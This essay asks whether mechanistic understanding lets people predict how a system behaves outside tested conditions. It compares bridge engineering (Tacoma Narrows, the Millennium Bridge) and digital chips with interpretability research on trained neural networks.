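# Why mechanistic knowledge of bridges and chips extrapolates, and whether reverse-engineered neural networks share this

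## What it takes to predict a system beyond its tested conditions

Extrapolation means predicting how a system will behave under conditions in which no one has observed it. Suppose a town wants to move a 60-tonne crane over a bridge that has never carried more than 40 tonnes. An engineer with the drawings can calculate the force the crane would put on each member and compare it with the strength laboratories have measured for that grade of steel. A tester who has only the log of past crossings knows that the bridge held every time, which is excellent evidence that it will hold another 40-tonne lorry but rather poor evidence that it will hold the crane.

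The tester and the engineer may make the same prediction and both be right, but they differ in warrant, the reasons that entitle someone to rely on a prediction. The tester has only behavioural evidence, meaning records of what a system did on particular inputs, not how it did it. Most of the engineer's reasons would hold even if nothing had ever crossed the bridge.

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day chatbots and image recognisers, do not fit either case neatly. A training procedure produces their inner workings, which nobody designs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find out how a trained network computes by examining and altering its internals. One major hope is that someone who has reverse-engineered a network will be able to predict its behaviour beyond tested conditions, as an engineer can with a bridge or chip.

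Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers who know how a network's parts work together can predict its behaviour in novel situations too. They want researchers to seek this knowledge because testing a network on every input it might meet is usually impossible. A vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty words. One of their examples is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with texts from the internet. When a paper label reading "phone" is stuck on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and written text, and the mistake is unsurprising to anyone who knows about those neurons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026)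 expresses the same hope for full understanding of a model, but acknowledges that current methods still struggle to detect failures on new kinds of data.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are much less confident. In a typical experiment, researchers alter part of a language model and measure how its outputs change over a set of prompts. Suppose that altering certain internal values makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests. The researchers have then learned that this alteration changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the alteration will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the refusal). Joshi and colleagues point to parts of networks that seemed to explain a behaviour on the test set but proved unreliable when the inputs changed.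 If they are right, reverse engineering is limited by the data behind it, as ordinary testing is, even though it uses better instruments.

### Mechanisms and invariance

The hope that reverse-engineered neural networks can be predicted beyond their tested conditions rests on the older idea that knowing how a thing works lets one predict more than knowing what it has done so far. A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and arrangement together produce a behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the nerve impulse, which is explained by the cell membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. A drug trial, by contrast, can establish that a drug cures people without showing anything about how it works.

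The philosopher James Woodward's work on invariance suggests why the extra detail helps with prediction. Suppose a relation E = f(C) gives the effect E for each value of the cause C. An intervention is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C. The relation is invariant under the interventions for which it still holds, and Woodward stresses in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the restoring force F of a spring of stiffness k at extension X. It holds over some range of extensions, beyond which the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², holds over a far wider range of masses and distances, though it too fails where general relativity starts to matter.

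Woodward offered this as an account of explanation, but it also applies to prediction. A relation is useful for predicting the effect of a change to the extent that it stays invariant under that change. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire, E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. This formula no longer holds if the wire is bent into a loop, so someone who found it by measuring straight wires would not know the loop's field. Someone who derived it from Coulomb's law, the general law of force between charges, could work out the loop's field by the same method, because Coulomb's law still holds.

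The spring equation F = −kX does not give the extension at which it stops being true. That limit has to come from another source, such as experience with broken springs or knowledge of the metal.

### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science, Daniel Steel examined how anyone can find out that a relation is invariant under conditions nobody has tested. Scientists often study one population, the model, because they cannot study the target directly. They may study rats in place of humans, for example, or a pilot scheme in place of a country. The crudest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume the result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy permits extrapolation most freely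 where ignorance is greatest, because the less one knows about the two populations, the fewer reasons one has for doubt.

The obvious repair is to require the same mechanism in both populations, but confirming this takes enough knowledge of the target to make extrapolation unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, and Khosrowi (2019) explains it in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose X causes Y in population A through an intermediate step Z. To confirm that the same mechanism operates in population B, one checks that X produces Z there and that Z produces Y there. These checks already establish that X causes Y in B, so the study of A contributes nothing.

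Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first establish the mechanism in the model step by step. They then compare the model and target only at stages where the two are likely to differ significantly, preferably late in the chain, at a bottleneck through which any effect on the outcome must pass. An earlier difference matters only if it changes later stages, so one comparison at the bottleneck can replace many earlier ones.

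Steel's worked example is aflatoxin, a family of poisons made by mould on spoiled food. The most common of them, AFB₁, causes cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People with more exposure do get more liver cancer, but those populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, which is also a leading cause of liver cancer, and deliberately exposing people in a trial would be unethical. To find out whether humans are more like rats or mice, researchers therefore compared the steps by which AFB₁ acts in each species. In the first phase of metabolism, all three species convert AFB₁ into the same product, though mice do so at a higher rate. In the second phase, mice detoxify that product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, the product binds to DNA at sites that contain guanine, one of the four DNA bases. Those cells then show unusually frequent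 mutations that replace a guanine–cytosine pair with an adenine–thymine pair. The same mutagenic effect appeared in human cells in the laboratory and in activated cancer genes of exposed rats, but not in the controls for those rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide to humans than the mouse.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, do not think this escapes the circle, partly because researchers have to extrapolate their knowledge of a mechanism too. Most of that knowledge comes from laboratory experiments that exclude interfering factors, and it is not obvious why such findings should extrapolate better than clinical trial results. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort stimulates enzymes that help to break down about half of known drugs, including many steroids. A clinical study looked for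 a resulting fall in androgenic steroids and did not find one, presumably because some other process compensated.

Steel could reply that researchers need to understand only a mechanism's bottlenecks, not all of it. Howick and colleagues anticipate this reply and ask how researchers know that they have found the bottlenecks and that no other pathway bypasses them. They give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat. The drugs reduce extra beats, which was expected to reduce sudden deaths, but they also set off a mechanism that nobody suspected. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomised 1,827 patients who had had a heart attack. Of those who took encainide or flecainide, 4.5% died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo.

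Howick and colleagues also argue that the aflatoxin comparison was circular after all, because it relied on studies of human material, which made the rats redundant. That seems too strong, since they themselves complain that the human evidence on the second phase came from laboratory work on blood samples rather than clinical outcomes. Such work cannot show a tumour, and the rat studies were needed to connect the mutations with cancer. The worry about bypasses is harder to answer, because checking some stages of a mechanism never rules out a path that nobody has thought of.

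Khosrowi adds that an effect is harder to predict when it has not yet happened in the target at all. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans, and the question was whether one had caused the other. Suppose instead that free bed nets have cut malaria in one region and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and people in some places have used theirs for fishing. Survey data cannot show how people in the new region would use the nets, because nobody there has any. Researchers could still test one part of the mechanism on its own by catching local mosquitoes and checking whether the nets' insecticide kills them.

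### Four questions for every case

Engineers depend heavily on tests of that kind. Whether the system is a bridge, a chip, an evolved circuit or a language model, it is useful to ask the same four questions about it. They are a working division and not an established scheme:

- Did anyone characterise the parts independently, by tests or laws that do not depend on the whole system under study?
- Is there a known composition rule, which yields the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour and arrangement of the parts, and do errors stay bounded when one applies it?
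- Does the actual object conform to the description that people use to reason about it?
- Does anyone know the description's range of validity, the conditions within which it holds?

Independent characterisation matters because it offers a way out of the circle. A measurement of steel in a laboratory presupposes nothing about the bridge.

The composition rule has to be considered separately, because good knowledge of the parts can still give a poor prediction of the whole. If every estimate is 1% too high, the predicted sum of a hundred positive contributions is also 1% too high, but the predicted product of a hundred positive factors is about 2.7 times the true value.

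Conformity fails when, for example, a builder uses the wrong bolts. Medical predictions often fail because they are applied outside their range of validity. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but then killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver metabolises the drug, and frail old people have reduced liver function, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected trouble. Their sceptical paper thus includes a case in which knowledge of a mechanism would have shown where the trial results stopped applying before elderly patients took the drug.

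### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Neurons come in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Programmers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but training sets the weights, of which a large model has billions. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

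Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most use the transformer design. Besides neurons, a transformer's layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head computes weights that add up to one and determine how much it draws from each token it can reach. Some heads follow a simple pattern. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) describes "1-back" heads, which attend to the preceding token, and induction heads, which help the model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and attention heads often don't match a single meaningful role.

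Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat its arithmetic exactly for any input. In this respect people know networks better than they know any bridge. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) treats the network itself as a causal model, in which the neurons are the variables and the weights fix how they depend on one another. But a complete list of a billion multiplications gives a human reader almost no idea what the network will do on an input that nobody has run. People do not know how training organised these computations, and interpretability researchers look for a description of that organisation that is much shorter than the full list.

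The extrapolator's circle therefore takes an odd form here. Model and target are the same object, with the same weights. Only the input changes, and the doubt is whether the short description still holds when it does. (One can also ask whether a finding about one network carries over to another, which is closer to Steel's original problem. Trott compared nine training runs at each of four model sizes. The 1-back heads appeared at about the same point in training, after some two billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably more.)

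A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out one task. Chris Olah and colleagues traced one that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. It spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Detectors for simple edges feed detectors for lines, which feed detectors for curves. The researchers built a replacement by setting the weights by hand according to this account, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, and most explanations have not passed one as demanding. But the replacement and the original could still respond differently to other images.

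Researchers find circuits by intervening in the network. In ablation, they remove a component or replace its value to see what depends on it. In activation patching, they replace an internal value with the one it takes on another input, to test what that value does. For example, suppose they copy a value from a run on a sentence about Paris into a run on a sentence about Rome. If the answer changes from "Italy" to "France", the value presumably encodes the identity of the city.

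Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that after an ablation, later components can partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. They compare this with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song immediately, while permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary deficit. An ablation therefore measures a part together with the reactions of everything around it, and so falls short of characterising the part independently.

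Faithfulness is how closely a proposed explanation or circuit reproduces what the full network does. Researchers usually measure it over a chosen set of inputs, and a high score measured this way is still behavioural evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) criticises papers that use such scores to support causal claims without stating the assumptions those claims need. More than one explanation can fit the same network. Williams and colleagues are less concerned about relying on behaviour, since in their view nobody can establish what an internal part of a brain or network does without looking at its effects on the output. That view is reasonable, but it means some dependence on observed behaviour is unavoidable.

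### Behaviour that generalises and knowledge that extrapolates

Knowledge of a network extrapolates when it correctly predicts the network's behaviour on new kinds of input. This is easily confused with generalisation, in which the network's own answers remain correct on such input. A network can generalise for reasons that no account of it covers, and a correct account can predict that the network will fail. Similarly, an engineer who correctly calculates that a crane heavier than any tested load will bring down a bridge has extrapolated successfully.

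To study this gap, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data, because each string satisfied both or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same sort.

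Li and colleagues then tried strings like "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Some networks applied the nesting rule and others applied the counting rule. A small group looked only at the first bracket, though they did not use this shortcut on familiar strings. No one could have distinguished these networks by their accuracy on familiar strings.

The networks' internals predicted, to a useful degree, which rule they would apply to unfamiliar strings. Some networks had attention heads that, on familiar strings, detected positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. This supports the hope that knowledge of a network's internals can extrapolate. But when the researchers ablated the heads, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule, so heads that predicted the rule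 did not always help implement it. Much of the confidence in the prediction comes from observing many similar networks on unfamiliar strings, and someone studying a single large model has no such population for comparison.

Huang and colleagues used mechanisms more directly, to predict when a language model would be wrong. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Using ordinary prompts, they located the internal values that carry the key intermediate result. They then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and the model's accuracy fell. They patched the internal value from each altered prompt into runs on prompts the model had answered correctly. If the output followed the patched value, the model was probably still using its usual method, so they predicted a correct answer; otherwise they predicted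 a mistake. On shifted inputs, this approach beat earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

Here, knowing the mechanism helps predict failure, which is often what a user most wants to know. But the method can only read the internal value after the model has processed the new prompt, whereas an engineer can judge whether a bridge will carry a crane before the crane arrives.

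## Bridges: calculation from tested materials, and where it failed

An engineer's judgement about the crane starts with tests on small pieces of steel that have never been in a bridge. In a laboratory, a machine grips a steel bar at both ends and pulls until the bar breaks, recording the force and the stretch. Engineers divide the force by the bar's cross-sectional area to get the stress, in megapascals (MPa). Ordinary structural steel springs back to its original length from any stress up to about 250 MPa. Above that it yields, meaning it stays stretched after the machine releases it.

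Few designers run this test themselves, because they can look up the results. In *What Engineers Know*, Pitt (2001) defends such "cookbook engineering" against people who look down on it, arguing that a good book of stress calculations works anywhere, "as long as you factor in the appropriate contingencies". The worst bridge failures have often involved a contingency that nobody knew to include.

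### A beam under a growing load

A steel beam with a span L of 6 m rests freely on a support at each end (it is "simply supported") and carries a load P at its centre. To calculate the beam's strength from the steel's strength, engineers need a composition rule, which here combines equilibrium and elasticity.

Equilibrium means the forces on a stationary object balance, so each support must push up with half the load, P/2. This force acts L/2 from the centre, so the bending moment at the centre (force times distance) is P/2 × L/2 = PL/4.

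Elasticity gives the stress that this moment causes. Bending squeezes the top of the beam and stretches the bottom, and both effects grow in proportion to the distance from mid-height. Below the yield point, stress is proportional to stretch, so it is greatest at the top and bottom edges. If one adds up the turning effect of the stresses over the whole cross-section, the peak stress comes out as the moment divided by S, the section modulus, which depends only on the size and shape of the cross-section:

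peak stress = PL / 4S

Suppose S is 500 cubic centimetres. A load of 10 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of a small car, then gives a peak stress of 30 MPa, and 40 kN gives 120 MPa. The stress reaches 250 MPa, and the steel begins to yield, near 83 kN. (The beam's own weight adds a few MPa, which this calculation ignores.)

A tester with no theory could attach a gauge to the bottom edge, hang loads of up to 10 kN from the beam, and fit a straight line through the readings. The line would rise by 3 MPa per kilonewton and would be accurate at 40 kN. But it would also continue straight past 83 kN, where the steel yields, to 120 kN and beyond, because the light-load readings don't show where yielding starts. The engineer knows that point from the laboratory's tests on steel bars, and so avoids Steel's circle.

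Stress in this formula is also proportional to load, so if the load is 5% heavier than the engineer thought, the stress is only 5% higher. (Chips control errors more actively, by restoring each signal to a clean value.) In a slender column, small errors can grow much more. If the column starts with a slight bow, a load P along its length multiplies the bow by roughly 1/(1 − P/P꜀), where P꜀ is the load at which a perfectly straight column would buckle. At half that load the bow doubles, and at nine-tenths of it the bow is ten times as large. Engineers therefore keep the load well below P꜀, where small imperfections remain small.

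The beam formula also holds only if the beam doesn't twist and bow sideways, a condition that doesn't appear in the formula. A long, narrow beam can fail this way before any of its steel yields. Engineers call this lateral torsional buckling, and they have to check for it separately or brace the beam to prevent it.

### The real beam and the margin for error

To check whether the real beam matches the one on paper, engineers can load it lightly and measure how far it sags. If the beam is 30 cm deep, elasticity theory predicts a sag of about 3 mm under 10 kN. A sag of 5 mm would suggest that someone had installed a smaller section or that a support was settling. The engineer compares these readings with a figure calculated beforehand, whereas the tester based the prediction entirely on similar readings.

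A light load test misses some faults, though. Weak and strong grades of steel stretch almost equally under a light load but yield at different stresses, so a beam of the wrong grade would pass the 10 kN test. Inspectors also need the steelmaker's test certificates, and they must return over the years to check for rust and cracks.

A safety factor allows for the remaining uncertainty. With a factor of 1.67, for example, the engineer permits a stress of only 150 MPa, which limits the load on this beam to 50 kN. The margin between 50 and 83 kN covers steel slightly weaker than the tables list, loads somewhat heavier than expected, and small inaccuracies in the formula. But the engineer still has to include the right forces in the calculation.

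In 1879, a storm blew the highest spans of Scotland's Tay Bridge into the river, along with a train carrying 75 passengers. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, reports in American Scientist (2004) that the bridge's designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what it might have been that night. The bridge may also no longer have matched its drawings. Researchers who enhanced old photographs of the wreckage found many broken fastenings, which suggested that passing trains had been racking a loose structure until the metal fatigued.

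### Tacoma Narrows

Bouch knew that wind pushes on bridges but used too low a figure for its force. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, in Washington State, left out a whole mechanism. The bridge opened in July 1940 and fell four months later in a wind of 42 miles per hour (68 km/h), which is strong but far from exceptional.

Leon Moisseiff, the designer, used deflection theory, which treats the cables and deck of a suspension bridge as one system. When traffic pushes the deck down, the cables change shape and carry more of the load. Older calculations left this out, so they overestimated how deep the girders of a long span had to be to carry its traffic. Engineers had also extended the theory to steady wind from the side.

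Within those limits the theory seems to have worked. Excessive oscillation destroyed the bridge, but the federal board that investigated the collapse found that it could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" in such designs. This was the first conclusion of the board's report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), as quoted in Griggs (2022).

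The theory had encouraged a very slender bridge. The main span was 853 m long and its girders were only 2.4 m deep, a ratio of about 350 to 1. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, adds that the span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge in New York, and that the deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as that bridge's. The girders were also solid plates. The Engineer's *This week in 1941* explains that wind could not blow through them as it would through an open lattice, so it flowed over and under the deck.

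As a result, the deck behaved like an aerofoil, according to WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. When it twisted, the wind met it at a new angle and the lift changed. If the changed lift pushes the deck the way it is already moving, the deck gains energy from the wind in each cycle. Friction in the structure normally makes vibrations die away, which engineers call damping. Once the wind supplies more energy than friction removes, the damping is in effect negative and the oscillation grows. Irvine (2009) lists this as the leading explanation of the collapse, though engineers still debate the details. Vortices shed by the deck probably caused the milder bouncing that drivers had noticed for months, but Structure magazine explains that such vibrations limit themselves as they grow.

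A steady-wind calculation misses this danger because it has no term for forces that depend on the deck's own motion. A safety factor does not help much either. Steel twice as strong would have been no stiffer, so the deck would have drawn energy from the wind in the same way until its motion was large enough to break the stronger steel.

An early warning came during construction, when workers felt the deck move. Cheruku (2018) describes how Burt Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, monitored the vibrations and studied ways to reduce them. Several other suspension bridges of the 1930s had also moved in the wind. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied earlier wind failures and fitted his bridges with stiffening trusses and diagonal stays. These worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the problem and gradually left out the trusses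 and stays. The replacement bridge at Tacoma had stiffening trusses.

### The London Millennium Bridge

Sixty years later, engineers missed another source of negative damping. The Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge 333 m long, opened over the Thames on 10 June 2000. According to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*, as many as 2,000 people were on it at once, and it swayed so much that some had trouble keeping their balance. ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades* reports that the sway reached 7 cm at about one cycle per second. The bridge closed two days after it opened.

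Designers had long known that walkers make footbridges bounce. They paid little attention to the sideways forces, which are about a tenth as large as the vertical ones, and assumed they would roughly cancel when people walked out of step. Few engineers knew of a 1993 account of the same effect on a Japanese bridge of similar size, which Newland (2003) mentions in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*.

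Arup, the firm that engineered London's Millennium Bridge, sent groups of walkers across it and measured the movement. The sway stayed small until the number of walkers reached a critical level, then jumped. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, the designers' article in Ingenia, reports that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck (F = kV).

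A force that is proportional to velocity and acts in the same direction is exactly what negative damping means. Pat Dallard and colleagues at Arup could therefore calculate how many walkers it takes to cancel the bridge's own damping. Suppose that the bridge sways f times a second, that a mass M effectively takes part in the sway, and that ζ is its damping ratio, a standard measure of how quickly vibrations die away. The bridge then resists its own motion with a force of 4πζfM times its velocity. Each walker at the middle of the span contributes −k to that coefficient. Walkers spread evenly along the span contribute half as much on average, since the deck hardly moves near its ends. Setting Nk/2 equal to 4πζfM gives the critical number:

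N = 8πζfM / k

Low (2004) gives k as 300 newton-seconds per metre. For an imaginary footbridge that sways once a second, with an effective mass of 100 tonnes and a damping ratio of 1%, the critical number is about 84 people. Doubling the damping doubles that number. Low states that the tests behind k covered only frequencies from 0.48 to 1.03 cycles per second. He proposed using the same k down to zero for the time being, and said that further tests were needed.

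Arup attributed the force to people falling into step with the swaying deck and so with one another. This became a textbook example of synchronisation and seemed to fit the evidence. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* presented a model of synchronised walking that closely predicted the results of the full-scale tests.

Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that people falling into step did not cause the swaying. In reports of about 30 bridges that had swayed under crowds, they found very little evidence that people had walked in step. The most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd had walked in time with the bridge. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded two sideways vibrations at once, and neither matched the average walking frequency. Famous footage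 from London shows people's heads and upper bodies rocking together, but does not show their footfalls.

Their alternative starts with two people who step at the same moment, one on the left foot and the other on the right. On a still deck, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck moves left during the step, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The difference between the two pushes acts in the direction the deck is already moving, so the two people add energy to the sway without changing pace.

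Belykh and colleagues then simulated a crowd that grew by one person every 10 or 20 seconds, using three models of walking. Walkers could not synchronise in the first model, could synchronise weakly in the second, and had a strong tendency to synchronise in the third. In every model, the sway began to grow rapidly at about the point where the walkers' average negative damping cancelled the bridge's own damping. Where synchronisation occurred, it came afterwards. These are simulations, and nobody knows exactly how people in a real crowd place their feet, but the first model shows that synchronisation isn't necessary for the sway to grow.

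Their formula for the critical number is the bridge's damping divided by the average negative damping per walker. Dallard's has the same form, since k is the average negative damping per walker, as measured on the bridge. Arup could measure how hard people pushed without knowing why they pushed that way. So the formula and the remedy, fitting dampers, both remained valid after the original explanation was abandoned. The bridge reopened in 2002.

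The mechanism a designer assumes starts to matter outside the tested range. To synchronise with a bridge that sways only 0.4 times a second, people would have to slow their steps by a factor of about 2.5, which they are unlikely to do. A designer who believed in synchronisation could conclude that such a bridge needs no dampers, and save money by leaving them out. Belykh and colleagues find that walkers can destabilise it anyway. Low's proposal to keep k constant at low frequencies was safer, even though he had no measurements there.

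### Designs extended beyond precedent

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. In several of the most prominent, they found that engineers had repeatedly extended a successful type of bridge until it met a problem that earlier examples had been too small or too sturdy to reveal. Brady gives the technical causes:

| Year | Bridge | Type | Cause of collapse |
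|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Lateral torsional buckling |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind load, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of compression members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, USA | Suspension | Oscillation in the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales; West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates, due to imperfect shape and stresses left by welding |

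Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Something that hardly mattered in the early examples came to dominate as the designs grew. For example, doubling every dimension of a beam doubles its length and increases both its weight and its section modulus eightfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. Petroski recalls in an article for AISC (2006) that Galileo knew of large ships and obelisks that broke up spontaneously after their builders had scaled them up from smaller successes.

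The Dee Bridge also shows that a record of success can be weak evidence that a design is safe. The government inspector who passed it in 1846 more or less admitted that he did so because many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well. He reasoned like the tester with the log of lorries. Steel box girders spread quickly in the 1960s in much the same way. Firth's *Learning from history* describes how the two collapses of 1970 killed 39 people while dozens of similar bridges were in use or under construction.

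The failures in the table came about 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested, only as a point for discussion, that this might be how long it took one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. Petroski used the interval to predict a major failure around 2000, most probably of a cable-stayed bridge. None came, and he counted the Millennium Bridge and a swaying footbridge in Paris instead, though neither fell down. If bridges that only swayed can count as failures, the pattern is not much use for prediction. The table also omits designs that went beyond precedent and stood, so it can't show how risky such designs are. The explanation that engineers remembered the method but forgot the conditions under which it held is more persuasive than the timing.

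### How much the laws contribute

Knowing the laws of physics is not enough to predict how a bridge will behave. The deck at Tacoma obeyed Newton's second law, F = ma, as strictly when it twisted as when it was still. Moisseiff knew that law, but he left one of the forces on the deck out of F.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's account of laws fits this case. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* (1999), she argues that regular behaviour is rare and requires what she calls a nomological machine, a fixed enough arrangement of parts with stable capacities and no outside interference. The planets follow nearly elliptical orbits because the solar system happens to be such a machine. The resistors and capacitors from a working circuit keep their properties when put in a paper bag, but they conduct no current there. She calls the absence of interference shielding, and even F = ma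 needs it to yield a regularity in how things move.

The beam is a small nomological machine. Its steel has a stable strength, its supports hold it in place, and bracing keeps it from twisting. The beam formula assumes that the supports stay in place, so it can be entirely correct and the bridge can still fail when a river removes one of them. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* covers more than 500 failures in the United States. Researchers attributed almost 53% of them to floods and scour (water washing away the ground under the foundations), and 20% to collisions and overloading.

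Cartwright also explains why some parts are easier to reason with than others. We can establish a body's electric charge without watching it attract or repel things, and we have explicit rules for combining its effects with those of other forces. She contrasts this with her own irritability, which people know about only because they have seen her irritable. Steel's yield strength is like charge, while a neural network component that researchers labelled by what it did on their test prompts seems closer to irritability.

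In a later paper, *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten stress that a list of parts and their arrangement explains a regular behaviour only together with the principles that govern those parts. These principles let engineers apply what they learn from one bridge failure to other bridges. Once they understood from Tacoma that wind can feed energy into a moving deck, they could look for the effect in decks of any shape, including ones that nobody had built, instead of only avoiding bridges that looked like Tacoma.

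But someone had to discover that engineers needed to look for the effect, and it took a collapse to make the profession study it. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, gave such discoveries a large place in his account of engineering knowledge. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) sets out his list of seven activities that produce this knowledge. Transfer from science is only one of them, and the others include experimental research, production and direct trial, which means putting the thing into use and seeing what happens. Vincenti also counted theories with ad hoc assumptions among engineers' theoretical tools, and even assumptions that engineers know to be false but find useful. Arup's F = kV would fit among these tools. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*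 (2001) describes how research engineers use experiments to find out how well a theory will serve designers.

Stacey and colleagues think that Vincenti neglected methods, meaning explicit procedures that engineers can teach one another. One of their examples is failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic search for ways a design might fail. It would be the natural way to catch an omitted mechanism, but it depends on what the people doing it know. Before the footbridge in Paris opened, testers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to expose dangerous vibrations. It still swayed on opening day, when people only walked. Joachim Scheer, who collected case histories of bridge failures, found that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of them. The Happy Pontist (2010), in a review of Scheer's *Failed Bridges*, explains that in many of the failures no one had considered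 the relevant possibility.

Engineers can also deal with possibilities they can't calculate by changing the bridge. Bracing stops a beam from twisting, so the simple formula holds. Stiffening trusses keep a deck from moving enough for the wind to amplify the motion. Belykh and colleagues admit that nobody knows how people in a real crowd will place their feet, and they found no set of frequencies that a designer could avoid to be safe. They advise giving the bridge plenty of damping, so that it stays steady however people walk.

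## Computer chips: standard parts that keep errors from adding up

Bridge engineers use dampers to limit how much walkers shake a footbridge. Chip designers similarly protect computations from electrical noise, but they build the protection into every part. A modern processor contains billions of transistors (electrically controlled switches), and a signal passes through long chains of them.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of lecture notes, begins with a design that lacks this protection. The design represents the brightness of each point in a picture by a voltage, from 0 V for black to 1 V for white, and sends it through a row of electronic blocks, each meant to copy its input exactly. Real blocks are never exact, and if each of 50 blocks adds 0.01 V, black comes out as mid-grey. The blocks can't correct the error because 0.01 V is also the right voltage for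 a slightly lighter point.

### How a gate restores a signal

Digital circuits use only two values, 0 and 1, and give each of them a range of voltages. A logic gate is a small circuit that computes a simple function of such values. The 7400, a classic 5-volt chip, contains four NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Texas Instruments (1983) specifies these limits for it:

| Value | Voltage a gate puts out | Voltage the next gate needs | Margin for noise |
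|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (low) | At most 0.4 V | At most 0.8 V | 0.4 V |
| 1 (high) | At least 2.4 V | At least 2 V | 0.4 V |

Suppose a gate sends a 0 as 0.3 V, and interference on the wire adds another 0.3 V. The next gate receives 0.6 V, which still counts as low. If its two inputs are tied together, it works as an inverter and puts out at least 2.4 V. If the next wire loses 0.3 V, at least 2.1 V arrives, which still counts as high, and a third gate turns it into a low output of at most 0.4 V, unaffected by either disturbance. A chain of a thousand gates could pick up 0.3 V of noise on every wire, which would add up to 300 V if it accumulated, and the final low output would still be at most 0.4 V.

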